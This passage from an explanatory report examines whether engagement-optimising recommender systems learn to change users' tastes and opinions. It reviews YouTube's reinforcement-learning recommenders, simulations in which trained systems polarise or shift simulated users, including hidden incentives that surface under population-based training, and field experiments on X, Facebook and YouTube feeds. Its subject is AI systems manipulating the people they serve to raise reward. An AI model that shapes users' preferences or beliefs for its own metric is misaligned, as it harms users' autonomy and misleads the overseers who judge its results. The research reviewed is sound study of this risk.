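Horizon also includes a tool that tests whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. Among other things, it checks that some recorded feature of the situation depends on the system's actions and helps to predict the reward. If there is no such feature, engineers can use a simpler method that estimates the return from each action separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that reinforcement learning adds nothing when a problem has no sequential structure. Passing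 the check means that the system's actions appear to change something that affects its later reward. That feature could be the number of notifications a person has had that day, or it could be a measure of her interests. An auditor who wanted to know whether a feed had an incentive to change its users could start by asking for a list of the features that pass this check.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that YouTube used to pick candidate recommendations from millions of videos. It learns by a method called REINFORCE, which makes a recommendation more likely in future if a lot of reward followed it. The model counts reward over four to ten hours, so it could learn to shape a viewer's preferences within an evening. In the bread example, recommending the loaf video would be worthwhile if the viewer then watched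 two baking videos. The model gets no credit for a change that takes a month to show.

Other details of the design make the bread strategy harder to learn. The model was one of many that proposed candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals before anyone saw them. If the ranking model used only immediate responses, it would put the loaf video near the bottom. The REINFORCE model also learned only from recommendations that received some reward, and a video that nobody clicked on received none. Our viewer ignores the loaf video nine times out of ten, and those recommendations would get no credit for her later interest in baking.

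A second YouTube experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of looking ahead. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) wrote that practical recommenders were still largely myopic. For three weeks they gave a small share of YouTube's users a homepage ranked by predicted long-term engagement, while a control group got the existing system, which optimised immediate engagement. The two models had the same inputs and network structure. People in the long-term group had sessions with significantly more engagement, so looking ahead produced gains that the myopic system had missed.

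The extra engagement may not have come from changing anyone's preferences. A long-horizon system can also raise engagement by recommending the first episode of a good series, or by testing whether the viewer likes an unfamiliar subject. Ie and colleagues mention testing a user's interests as one reason to accept less engagement in the short term. They measured engagement, which would rise whether or not preferences changed.

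Later work has tried to optimise for longer-term outcomes. The Google Research page *Minmin Chen*, about the lead researcher of the REINFORCE work, describes a study of one of the largest recommendation platforms. Among users who initially visited equally often, the researchers looked for patterns of behaviour that predicted more frequent visits over five months. They then used these patterns as rewards for a reinforcement-learning recommender. This removes the need to wait five months for each result, so a system with a short training horizon may still be optimised for a distant goal. The patterns are also another proxy, because getting other users to behave in these ways may not make them visit more often.

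*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023) also focuses on return visits. In a talk listed on QCon SF's *Speaker*, the Meta engineer Gaurav Chakravorty presents user retention as the real goal of recommendation. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Makeev and colleagues (2026) work on choosing candidates for their value to a whole session. Researchers clearly want recommenders to optimize for longer-term results, and large companies have run some that do, but it is much less clear how many of today's feeds depend on them.

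### Would the gain disappear in the noise?

zdgroff suspected that any gain from changing people would be lost in noise. The bread example avoids this problem only because its numbers are generous. Suppose instead that the loaf video raises the viewer's chance of clicking on baking videos from 40% to 40.1%. It now takes 300 later recommendations just to recover the 0.3 clicks the app gave up. After 1,000, the app is ahead by 0.7 clicks out of about 400, while chance alone typically moves one viewer's total by about 15. If the effect also fades by 1% with each recommendation, it can never bring in more than 0.1 clicks in all, and showing the loaf video is a mistake however far ahead the system looks.

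Noise is less of an obstacle when a company can average over many people. If viewers were otherwise alike, a difference of 0.7 clicks would be statistically significant with two groups of about 4,000. Real viewers vary more, but platforms have very large numbers of them. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues detected a 0.07% rise in viewing time, less than half the gain in this example. So a company could notice such a gain and keep the version of its feed that produced it, without learning that the version worked by changing people.

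A learning algorithm has a harder task than the company, because it has to work out which of hundreds of recommendations led to the later clicks. The YouTube model learned mostly from recommendations made by earlier systems, and it corrected for this by giving more weight to those that the earlier systems had rarely made. Such weights can become so large that a few lucky clicks dominate what the model learns, so Chen and colleagues capped them. When they relaxed the cap, viewing time fell by 0.52%. Noise was a problem even with rewards that arrived within hours, and it would probably be worse for a small change in someone's tastes that took months to increase engagement.

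zdgroff's other point, that existing tastes offer bigger gains, is weaker. A system can show people what they like and still choose, among equally attractive items, those that make them click more later. The two aims compete only when changing the user costs clicks now. zdgroff may well be right that the recommenders of 2021 had not learned to make that sacrifice, but the cheaper kind of influence requires a much smaller effect, and extreme political content may be an example if people already click on it readily.

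Ie and colleagues' experiment would need only one more step to become the kind of test zdgroff sketched. After the three weeks, the company would give both groups the same feed and see whether they still chose different things.

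## What do simulated recommenders do when they can change their users?

Researchers who have no platform to experiment on can build a small simulated one. They write the rules for how a recommendation changes a user, so they know the user's preferences at every step, which no real company does. They can also train different systems on identical users and see which of them exploit the rules. The drawback is that the simulated users behave only as the researchers programmed them to.

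### A predictor that gives up accuracy

Krueger and colleagues began with a simple test with no users. At each step a learner predicts two random numbers, and its score is its squared error, so lower is better. The second number always varies around zero with a variance of 1. The first varies around zero with variance σ² while a hidden switch is on, and is exactly zero while the switch is off. The switch is off at the next step only if the learner's prediction for the *second* number is above 0.5.

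The most accurate prediction for both numbers is zero. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25, but makes the first number perfectly predictable at the next step, which removes an expected squared error of σ². If σ² is above 0.25, a learner that counts later errors does better by making the worse prediction. The loaf video similarly brought a small loss at first and made later steps easier. Krueger and colleagues counted the learner as failing if it used the switch.

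Learners that only adjusted their predictions to reduce the current error passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, the outer process that copies the best learners over the worst. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often failed, although the measure of error had not changed.

Their other test is a game that a learner plays against its own past self. A learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. Always cooperating therefore earns half a point more per round than always defecting, but a myopic learner should defect because it doesn't count the next round. Population-based training again produced a lot of cooperation among supposedly myopic learners, even when it compared them after every round. This is surprising, since one round is too short to see any later benefit. The researchers' explanation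 is that a learner that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating a round ago, so it is collecting the point it earned then. Something similar might happen if a company compared two long-running versions of a feed on one day's clicks, because each version would already have had months to change its users.

*Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring, sometimes failed even without copying. In 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated, even with a discount factor of zero. This result is fragile because it depended on starting the learner in a particular state with an artificial memory of having defected. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect.

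Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. If 20 versions of the video app serve 20 viewers, each version moves to a different viewer after every recommendation. A version that shows the loaf video loses a click, and some other version collects the extra clicks later, so selecting the best versions no longer favours the one that changed the viewer. With swapping, the unwanted behaviour fell to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and Q-learning passed every time. The worst exception was with only ten learners and copying after every round, when learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

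### Readers who drift

The same researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender predicts what she will click on and puts an article at the top, and she clicks on something. How often readers of her type visit in future depends on how much they like the top article. Their interest in the top article's type also rises, whatever it was before. The recommender's score is the accuracy of its predictions.

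The researchers ran 20 learners with population-based training and 20 without it, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the readership change faster and readers' interests move further overall. One type of reader typically dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

A recommender might change its readers more just because it chooses articles more accurately, so the researchers also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training, but at low accuracy it produced less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can respond to the incentive. If so, the fact that a weak recommender passes a safety check is little evidence that its stronger successor is safe. The evidence for this is slight, though, since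 even the strongest learner in the study was a small neural network predicting clicks on ten kinds of article.

Context swapping did not work on the news site. It had no clear effect on how much readers changed when recommenders used population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning when they didn't. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this problem. All the recommenders start with the same readership, but the readerships become different over time, so swapping makes a recommender that has adapted to one readership serve another. Real audiences differ from the start, so the method probably wouldn't transfer easily to them.

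### Right-wing articles for left-wing users

In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a feed makes 30 recommendations to each user. Every article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the system gets one point for each click. Its only information about the user is how many articles it has shown her from each source and how many of those she clicked on.

The simulation has five users. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for any other. The "moderate left" user starts at 30% for left-wing articles, 25% for centrist ones and 10% for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist starts at 40% for centrist articles and 20% for the rest.

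Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a rule for polarisation, inspired by Christopher Bail and colleagues' finding that seeing opposing views on social media made some people more partisan. Whenever the system shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on *left-wing* articles by a random factor that averages above 1, with the chance capped at 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while centrist users stay the same.

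The researchers trained the system by Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks counted almost fully. The policy it learned for left-wing users has three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly shows centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks reveal what sort of user is reading. In the second quarter, it mostly shows right-wing articles, which left-wing users seldom click on but which make them more partisan. In the second half, it shows them left-wing articles, which they now click on more often. For right-wing users, the policy swaps the left-wing and right-wing articles, and the centrist user gets mostly centrist articles. The same phases appeared with users who were not included in training, such as one who began with a 50% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 5% chance for the others.

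The system's gain from this is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude policy, which picks sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever has done best, earned similar rewards. They see this as a further reason for concern, because repeated training kept producing the polarising policy even though other policies would have done about as well.

The crude policy is an imperfect comparison, however, because about a third of its first ten articles come from the opposing side, which polarises people by accident. Suppose that each right-wing article raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a tenth. Showing her only left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. The crude policy would bring about 13, provided it then settled on the right source. A system that used eight recommendations to identify her, then showed her seven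 right-wing articles and fifteen left-wing ones, would get about 14. If it had identified her at once, it could have got about 18. On these figures, the system loses most of the possible gain while identifying whom to polarise. A real platform, which already has years of her clicks, would lose much less.

### Planning ahead and the user's original tastes

Carroll and colleagues represent each possible taste and each item as a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, which is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. Users expect future feeds to look like the most common items in the current one, and they gradually adopt tastes that such feeds would satisfy.

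The simulated users' tastes start at around 130 degrees on the circle. Users choose more consistently when their tastes are at 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. The effect is stronger at 270 degrees, which is much further from where they start. A system trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon drove users strongly towards one region, well away from their original tastes. A myopic system pushed them in the same direction, but less far.

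Carroll and colleagues compare these changes with *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would happen if a random recommender chose the items. This baseline is meant to approximate how someone's tastes would develop if she could see everything and choose for herself, though the word "natural" is open to dispute. In the simulation, users with a random feed drifted mostly towards 80 degrees.

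The researchers could then score each system's recommendations in three ways: by the user's actual tastes at the time, by the tastes she started with, and by the tastes she would have had with a random feed. The table gives the average total per user over 1,000 simulated histories.

| System | Actual tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
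| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

When the simulated recommender looked further ahead, engagement rose from 5.71 to 7.49. An engineer who saw only those figures would have called this an improvement. But by the users' original standards, the recommendations had become worthless, with a score of −0.08.

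The penalised systems have an objective that charges them for the gap between the first score and each of the others. Let r be engagement under the user's actual tastes, r₀ the score under her initial tastes and rₙ the score under the tastes she would have had with a random feed. With penalty weights a and b, the objective is:

r − a(r − r₀) − b(r − rₙ) = (1 − a − b)r + ar₀ + brₙ

Carroll and colleagues weighted the three scores equally, which corresponds to setting a and b to one third. A system that turned a cook into a football fan would still score well on r by showing her football, but it would score badly on r₀ because she wouldn't have watched football before the change.

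The penalised long-horizon system scored 6.21 under users' initial tastes, far above any of the others. Some improvement was to be expected, since the researchers trained it partly on that score. But planning ahead also did the most to serve users' original tastes once the objective included them, even though it had moved users furthest when engagement was the only goal.

Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, which left the system below the plain myopic one. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would. The penalised myopic system got more engagement than the unpenalised one. This is possible because a myopic system doesn't optimise total engagement, so changing its objective can raise the total by chance.

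A real company couldn't calculate these scores directly, because it doesn't know how its users' tastes change. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to predict users' next choices, and used it in place of the true rules. A penalised system trained with this network did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users. The network was less good at measuring the damage, giving the unpenalised long-horizon system an estimated score of 1.28 under initial tastes when the true score was −0.08. Its estimates still placed that system below the penalised one, but an auditor relying on them would have greatly underestimated the problem.

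### How myopic systems move people

A recommender can change its users even if it always shows them what they are most likely to click on next. Suppose our viewer clicks on 42% of baking videos and 40% of travel videos, and that each video the app shows her raises her chance of clicking on that kind by one percentage point, up to 60%. A myopic app shows her baking every time. After 18 videos she clicks on 60% of baking videos and 40% of travel videos, so her slight preference for baking has become a strong one. If the app had happened to start with three travel videos, she would have been more likely to click on travel than baking, by 43% to 42%. The app would then have kept showing her travel, and she would have ended up with a strong preference for that instead.

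This is a *feedback loop*, in which the system learns from her behaviour, changes it through its recommendations, and learns from the result. Carroll and colleagues cite simulations by Jiang and colleagues (2019) and Chaney and colleagues (2018) as evidence that even myopic systems can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. The loop also explains why readers on Krueger and colleagues' news site drifted under ordinary training. Interest in the top article always rose, so any recommender would have changed the readers, and only the *extra* change is evidence about incentives.

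People can move even when the recommender learns nothing at all. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models someone whose initial opinion is x₀, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a platform that keeps showing her articles with opinion u₀. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at

ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where η is the weight her initial opinion keeps. Someone who starts firmly against a proposal, at −1, and sees only articles in favour, at 1, ends up at −0.4 if η is 0.7. If she clicks less and less over time, she returns to her original opinion. She can also adjust how much she clicks so as to keep the drift within a limit she chooses. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, find conditions under which such a user is better off ignoring some recommendations, despite seeing less content. The users in the three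 earlier simulations have no such defence, which probably makes them easier to move than people who notice what their feed is doing.

A user's feed can also change permanently while her tastes stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how this can happen when a recommender has underestimated her interest in a subject. A temporary intervention prompts her to respond to that subject, the recommender learns from her responses, and it keeps showing her more of it after the intervention ends. To an outside observer, this looks much as if the feed had given her a new taste.

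### Language models as users

Recent simulations often replace the hand-written rules with a language model that plays the user. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games. A language model wrote each shopper's initial profile from real Amazon purchase records. In each of 15 rounds, the recommender offered the shopper a list, the language model picked one product, and the researchers retrained the recommender on everyone's choices. Every so often, the language model also revised the profile to reflect the shopper's choices.

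They compared two traditional recommenders, which score whole products, with two *generative* ones, which produce a product's code piece by piece. The generative recommenders generally kept each shopper's recommendations more varied, and were slower to make different shoppers' recommendations alike. The range of codes they used still narrowed over the rounds, but it narrowed less in larger models, which could still recommend more of the niche products.

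This is direct evidence about feedback loops and what people get to see, but only indirect evidence about what they want. The design also limits how far a shopper can change, because every revised profile keeps the original as an anchor. On Krueger and colleagues' news site, by contrast, each article at the top of the page strengthened readers' interest in its subject. Both are assumptions, and they affect the results in opposite directions.

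Other researchers have simulated opinions. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), a language model receives a recommended post and a description of how stubborn the user is, then chooses which of 11 positions, from one extreme to the other, the user now holds. The researchers don't need a formula for how posts change opinions, but their results depend on whether the model responds as a person would. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), which gives simulated users a daily life to make them more realistic, acknowledges that the model-generated circumstances may miss abrupt shifts in preference, which are among the most important changes to detect.

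Researchers who use a language model still have to make other choices. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) uses a feed that mildly favours posts matching a user's interests. The paper acknowledges that this could create echo chambers by itself, and varies the feed's size and weights to check.

*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests a model of users as a practice environment for long-horizon recommenders, and compares the total engagement that different recommenders earn over ten turns. The simulated users' predicted engagement depends on their history, and it changes if the researchers change past five-star ratings to one star. A recommender trained in this environment could in principle learn to shape that history. A higher total wouldn't show whether it had done so or had found better items. Scoring its recommendations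 by the users' initial tastes, as Carroll and colleagues did, would help to tell.

### Did the researchers build in the answer?

It is hardly surprising that a recommender learns to change its users in a simulation that rewards it for doing so, and the researchers largely accept this. Krueger and colleagues state that users on their simulated news site change "by construction", and call the site an extremely crude representation of reality. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and note that real settings may not have this property. They also made users more predictable when their preferences fell in certain regions, so the simulation assumes Russell's claim about extremists instead of testing it.

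The researchers did not decide in advance which systems would exploit these rules. On the news site, the same readers changed more under one training method than under another at the same accuracy. Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon system moved the same users further than the myopic one did. Kasirzadeh and Evans's centrist is a useful control, because the system left her alone when it had no way to change her. These comparisons support the claim that if recommendations can make people more profitable to serve, standard training methods can produce a system that exploits this, even if nobody intends it to manipulate users.

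Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment shows that polarising users was the best strategy in their simulation, but it is weaker evidence about whether a commercial system would find that strategy. They used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy given enough training. The deep versions that large platforms use might settle on a good policy that doesn't polarise anyone. A simulated recommender can also train on as many users as it needs, without any of them complaining or leaving.

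The results depend heavily on how people respond to what they see. If right-wing articles made left-wing users more moderate, the same algorithm would gain no clicks by showing them. If the articles do polarise people, the size of the effect matters. For the strong left user in the earlier example, once the system has identified her, opening with a right-wing article loses an average of 0.3 clicks, with 29 recommendations left to recover them. The article increases total clicks only if it raises her chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40% to at least 41% and keeps it there. If the effect fades by a tenth with each later recommendation, the article has to raise her chance to about 43%. Only experiments on people can show whether one article can do that to a real reader.

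## Do real feeds change what people think and want?

The best evidence that a real feed can change people's opinions comes from X. In the summer of 2023, its users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the newest posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up with more conservative views on several issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who moved the other way ended up with much the same views as those who stayed on the algorithmic feed.

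### Switching X's algorithm on

The polling firm YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. X's default is the algorithmic feed, which 76% of the participants were already using. The other 24% were using the chronological feed. The researchers then moved about half of each group, chosen at random, to the other feed. This let them measure the effect of switching the algorithm on in the group of about 1,200 chronological users, and the effect of switching it off in the group of about 3,800 algorithmic users.

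The first row of the table shows an average score out of 100 for how much people prioritised issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows show percentages of people.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Think the investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
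| Have no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on raised Republican priorities by 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that would fit the data) of 0.7 to 8.7. The effect was 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) on views of the criminal investigations into Trump and 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) on views of Zelensky, Ukraine's president. Each true effect could therefore be anywhere from slight to substantial.

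With so many questions, a few answers might have shifted by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). That shift would take someone from the 50th percentile of the sample to about the 55th.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one. The measure changed by only 0.004 standard deviations.

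The researchers paid participants to use an assigned feed, and about 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. Among those whose browsers the researchers could check, 89% were on the right feed. The main results compare everyone by assigned feed, including people who ignored the instruction, and the estimates for people who complied are very similar.

About 18% of participants also dropped out between the surveys. Of the 6,043 who completed the first, 4,965 completed the second. The methods form published with the paper gives attrition as 21.8%, perhaps because it also counts people who left partway through the first survey. Attrition would be a serious problem if, for example, the algorithm had driven liberals out of the study. But the two feeds lost almost equal shares of people, and the researchers found that their conclusions held under pessimistic assumptions about who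 had left.

Participants knew which feed they were using, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That is less likely to explain which accounts they followed on X. Most of the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

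The experiment was large enough to detect an effect in the other direction. Among people who switched the algorithm off, Republican priorities rose by an estimated 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about two points, which rules out a fall anywhere near 4.7 points.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists' accounts. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts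 than those of people who had never switched.

Someone who has used the algorithm for years has probably followed such accounts already, and they stay in her feed when she turns the algorithm off. Similarly, a viewer who has subscribed to a baking channel keeps getting its videos after the app stops recommending them.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because the researchers randomised the feed, not the accounts people followed. Only 2,387 participants shared their account names, and only about 560 of those had started on the chronological feed. The share following a conservative account rose by 3.7 points, half the rise in the share without a positive view of Zelensky, so new follows probably don't explain everything. Opinions can also last without a feed reinforcing them. Someone who has stopped liking Zelensky won't necessarily like him again just because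 she sees fewer posts attacking him.

The two groups of users also differed to begin with. People on the chronological feed were older, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for serious news. The pattern remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

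The table offers some support for their account. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm had nearly the same priorities and views of Zelensky as people who had been on it all along. One would expect this if the long-standing users had already changed in the same way, but groups this different could also match by coincidence.

### Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Before this experiment, the best-known result was that feed algorithms had no significant political effect. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram from the default algorithms to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw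 less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarisation did not change significantly.

Two related experiments on Facebook didn't change people's attitudes either. In one, according to the science news site Scimex, removing reshared posts cut the political news in people's feeds by more than half. People knew less about the news as a result, but they were no less polarised. In the other, reducing content from like-minded sources didn't change political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

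All of these experiments took something away from people who had been using the algorithm, often for years. Gauthier and colleagues got the same null result when they turned off the algorithm for people on X. The Facebook experiments are therefore good evidence that turning off an algorithm for a few months doesn't undo any political effects it had, but poor evidence that it had none. Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm's choices. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving during the 2020 election may have reduced votes for Trump, but the effect didn't reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

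In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to add an influence instead of removing one. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and stocked it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage and YouTube's real recommendations. After each video, participants chose the next from a list of four. Some participants saw two videos that shared the last video's political slant and two that opposed it, while others saw three that shared it and one that opposed it. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes.

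The more one-sided lists changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their policy opinions. The researchers measured these opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest average shifts that their three experiments of this type could reliably detect were 0.02 to 0.04. The only significant effect on committed liberals or conservatives was a shift of 0.03 among conservatives in one experiment. The experiments could detect persuasion when it happened, because giving moderates a conservative first video instead of a liberal one produced effects two or three times the smallest detectable shift.

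A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. Watching increasingly extreme videos had no clear polarising effect compared with watching videos that stayed equally extreme. The researchers had to build the escalating sequences themselves because YouTube's real recommendations didn't become more extreme, and were slightly more moderate after an extreme video.

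The four experiments included 8,883 people, which makes a large immediate effect on the average viewer unlikely, at least on these two issues. The experiments can't rule out an effect that builds up over months, or one confined to a few people. If one viewer in a hundred moved half the length of the scale, the average would shift by only 0.005, too little for the experiments to detect. Liu and colleagues also note that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, after critics accused it of radicalising viewers, and that earlier versions may have had effects that later ones lack.

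### Taking hostile posts out of the feed

How hostile a feed's posts are may matter more politically than which side they come from. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2024 in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

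The researchers left the feeds alone for the first three days of the ten-day experiment. For the next week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added extra ones to the feeds of another, with a separate control group for each. The day after the experiment ended, 1,256 people rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party (0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between America's parties.

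Both intervals come close to zero, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The extension cut one group's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and raised the other's by only 23%, yet the two effects were about equally large. Still, the effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

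*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment of this type. For six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. Some of its five alternative algorithms favoured constructive posts, and others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees and lowered the researchers' broader index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations.

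The effect is small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Even so, the experiment suggests that a feed can affect feelings about opponents for longer than a week.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform | Length | Change to the feed | Opinions on issues | Feelings about parties |
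|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Algorithm on | More conservative | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Algorithm off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Algorithm off | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube | 23 minutes | More one-sided | Almost no change | No substantial change |
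| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1 week | Fewer hostile posts | Not a main outcome | 2.1 degrees warmer to opponents |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | 6 months | More constructive posts or news | Not a main outcome | Gap 1.5 degrees narrower |

The length of the experiments alone can't explain the pattern, since one week of fewer hostile posts had an effect and three months without Facebook's algorithm did not. Whether people were already used to an algorithm explains more, but not everything. Most people in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues had presumably used X's algorithm for a long time, and their feelings still changed within days. Their experiment also changed feeds much more precisely than a switch to a chronological feed, which removes some hostile posts and brings in others, along with a lot of unrelated material. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain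 similarly says that adjusting which side people hear from often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect.

Platforms also differ in what their algorithms promote. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one reduced the amount of political content people saw on X but increased it on Facebook and Instagram. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the researchers who worked with Meta could test only changes the company had approved.

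Some of the apparent disagreement may come from imprecise estimates. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable change in partisanship and affective polarisation, but their estimate has a margin of error of nearly 0.04 standard deviations. An effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found would fall well within that margin. The comparison is rough because the two indexes aren't identical, but both findings can be right.

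### What feeds teach the people who post

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people and left the rest of the platform as it was, so they can't detect an effect that reaches everyone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking has such an effect, because it spreads some messages further than others and people who post learn which ones. Over time, this changes the supply of posts for everyone, including people who use a chronological feed.

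Suppose 5% of posts on a platform were hostile before it introduced engagement ranking, and the share then rose to 10% as writers learned that hostile posts get more replies. The chronological feed now contains 10% hostile posts, and the algorithmic feed, which ranks them higher, contains 12%. An experiment comparing the two feeds will measure the effect of a two-point difference, although the ranking caused a seven-point increase.

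Clementson's article is a commentary and doesn't measure how large this effect is. People do seem to tailor their posts to the algorithm, as with the very short videos on TikTok and the posts begging for replies that X now labels. Stray and colleagues also expect that their algorithms would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because creators would then have different incentives. A platform could test this by changing the ranking for entire communities whose members mostly read one another, such as speakers of a particular language, and comparing what they write with what people write elsewhere.

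Feeds can also influence what people post. If a user starts writing angrier posts because they get more replies, the feed has changed her behaviour and may eventually change what she enjoys writing. In an experiment that changes only what she reads, her angrier posts would still get more replies.

Opinions can also spread beyond the platform. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that journalists and politicians are very active on X and carry its arguments into the traditional media. People in a control group may hear the same arguments on the news.

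### Opinions are not tastes

Russell's argument is about preferences, while these experiments mostly measured opinions and feelings. Policy priorities come closest to preferences, because they concern what people want the government to do. But someone who has read fifty posts about burglaries may rank crime higher only because she now believes there is more of it.

Following a new account is ambiguous in the same way. A conservative who follows an activist she found through the algorithm may have acquired a new taste, or she may have discovered someone she would always have liked. It would help to tell these apart if researchers gave people from both feeds the same information and options some time afterwards, but none of these experiments did. Piccardi and colleagues took their final measurements the day after the intervention, and Gauthier and colleagues took theirs while people were still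 on their assigned feeds.

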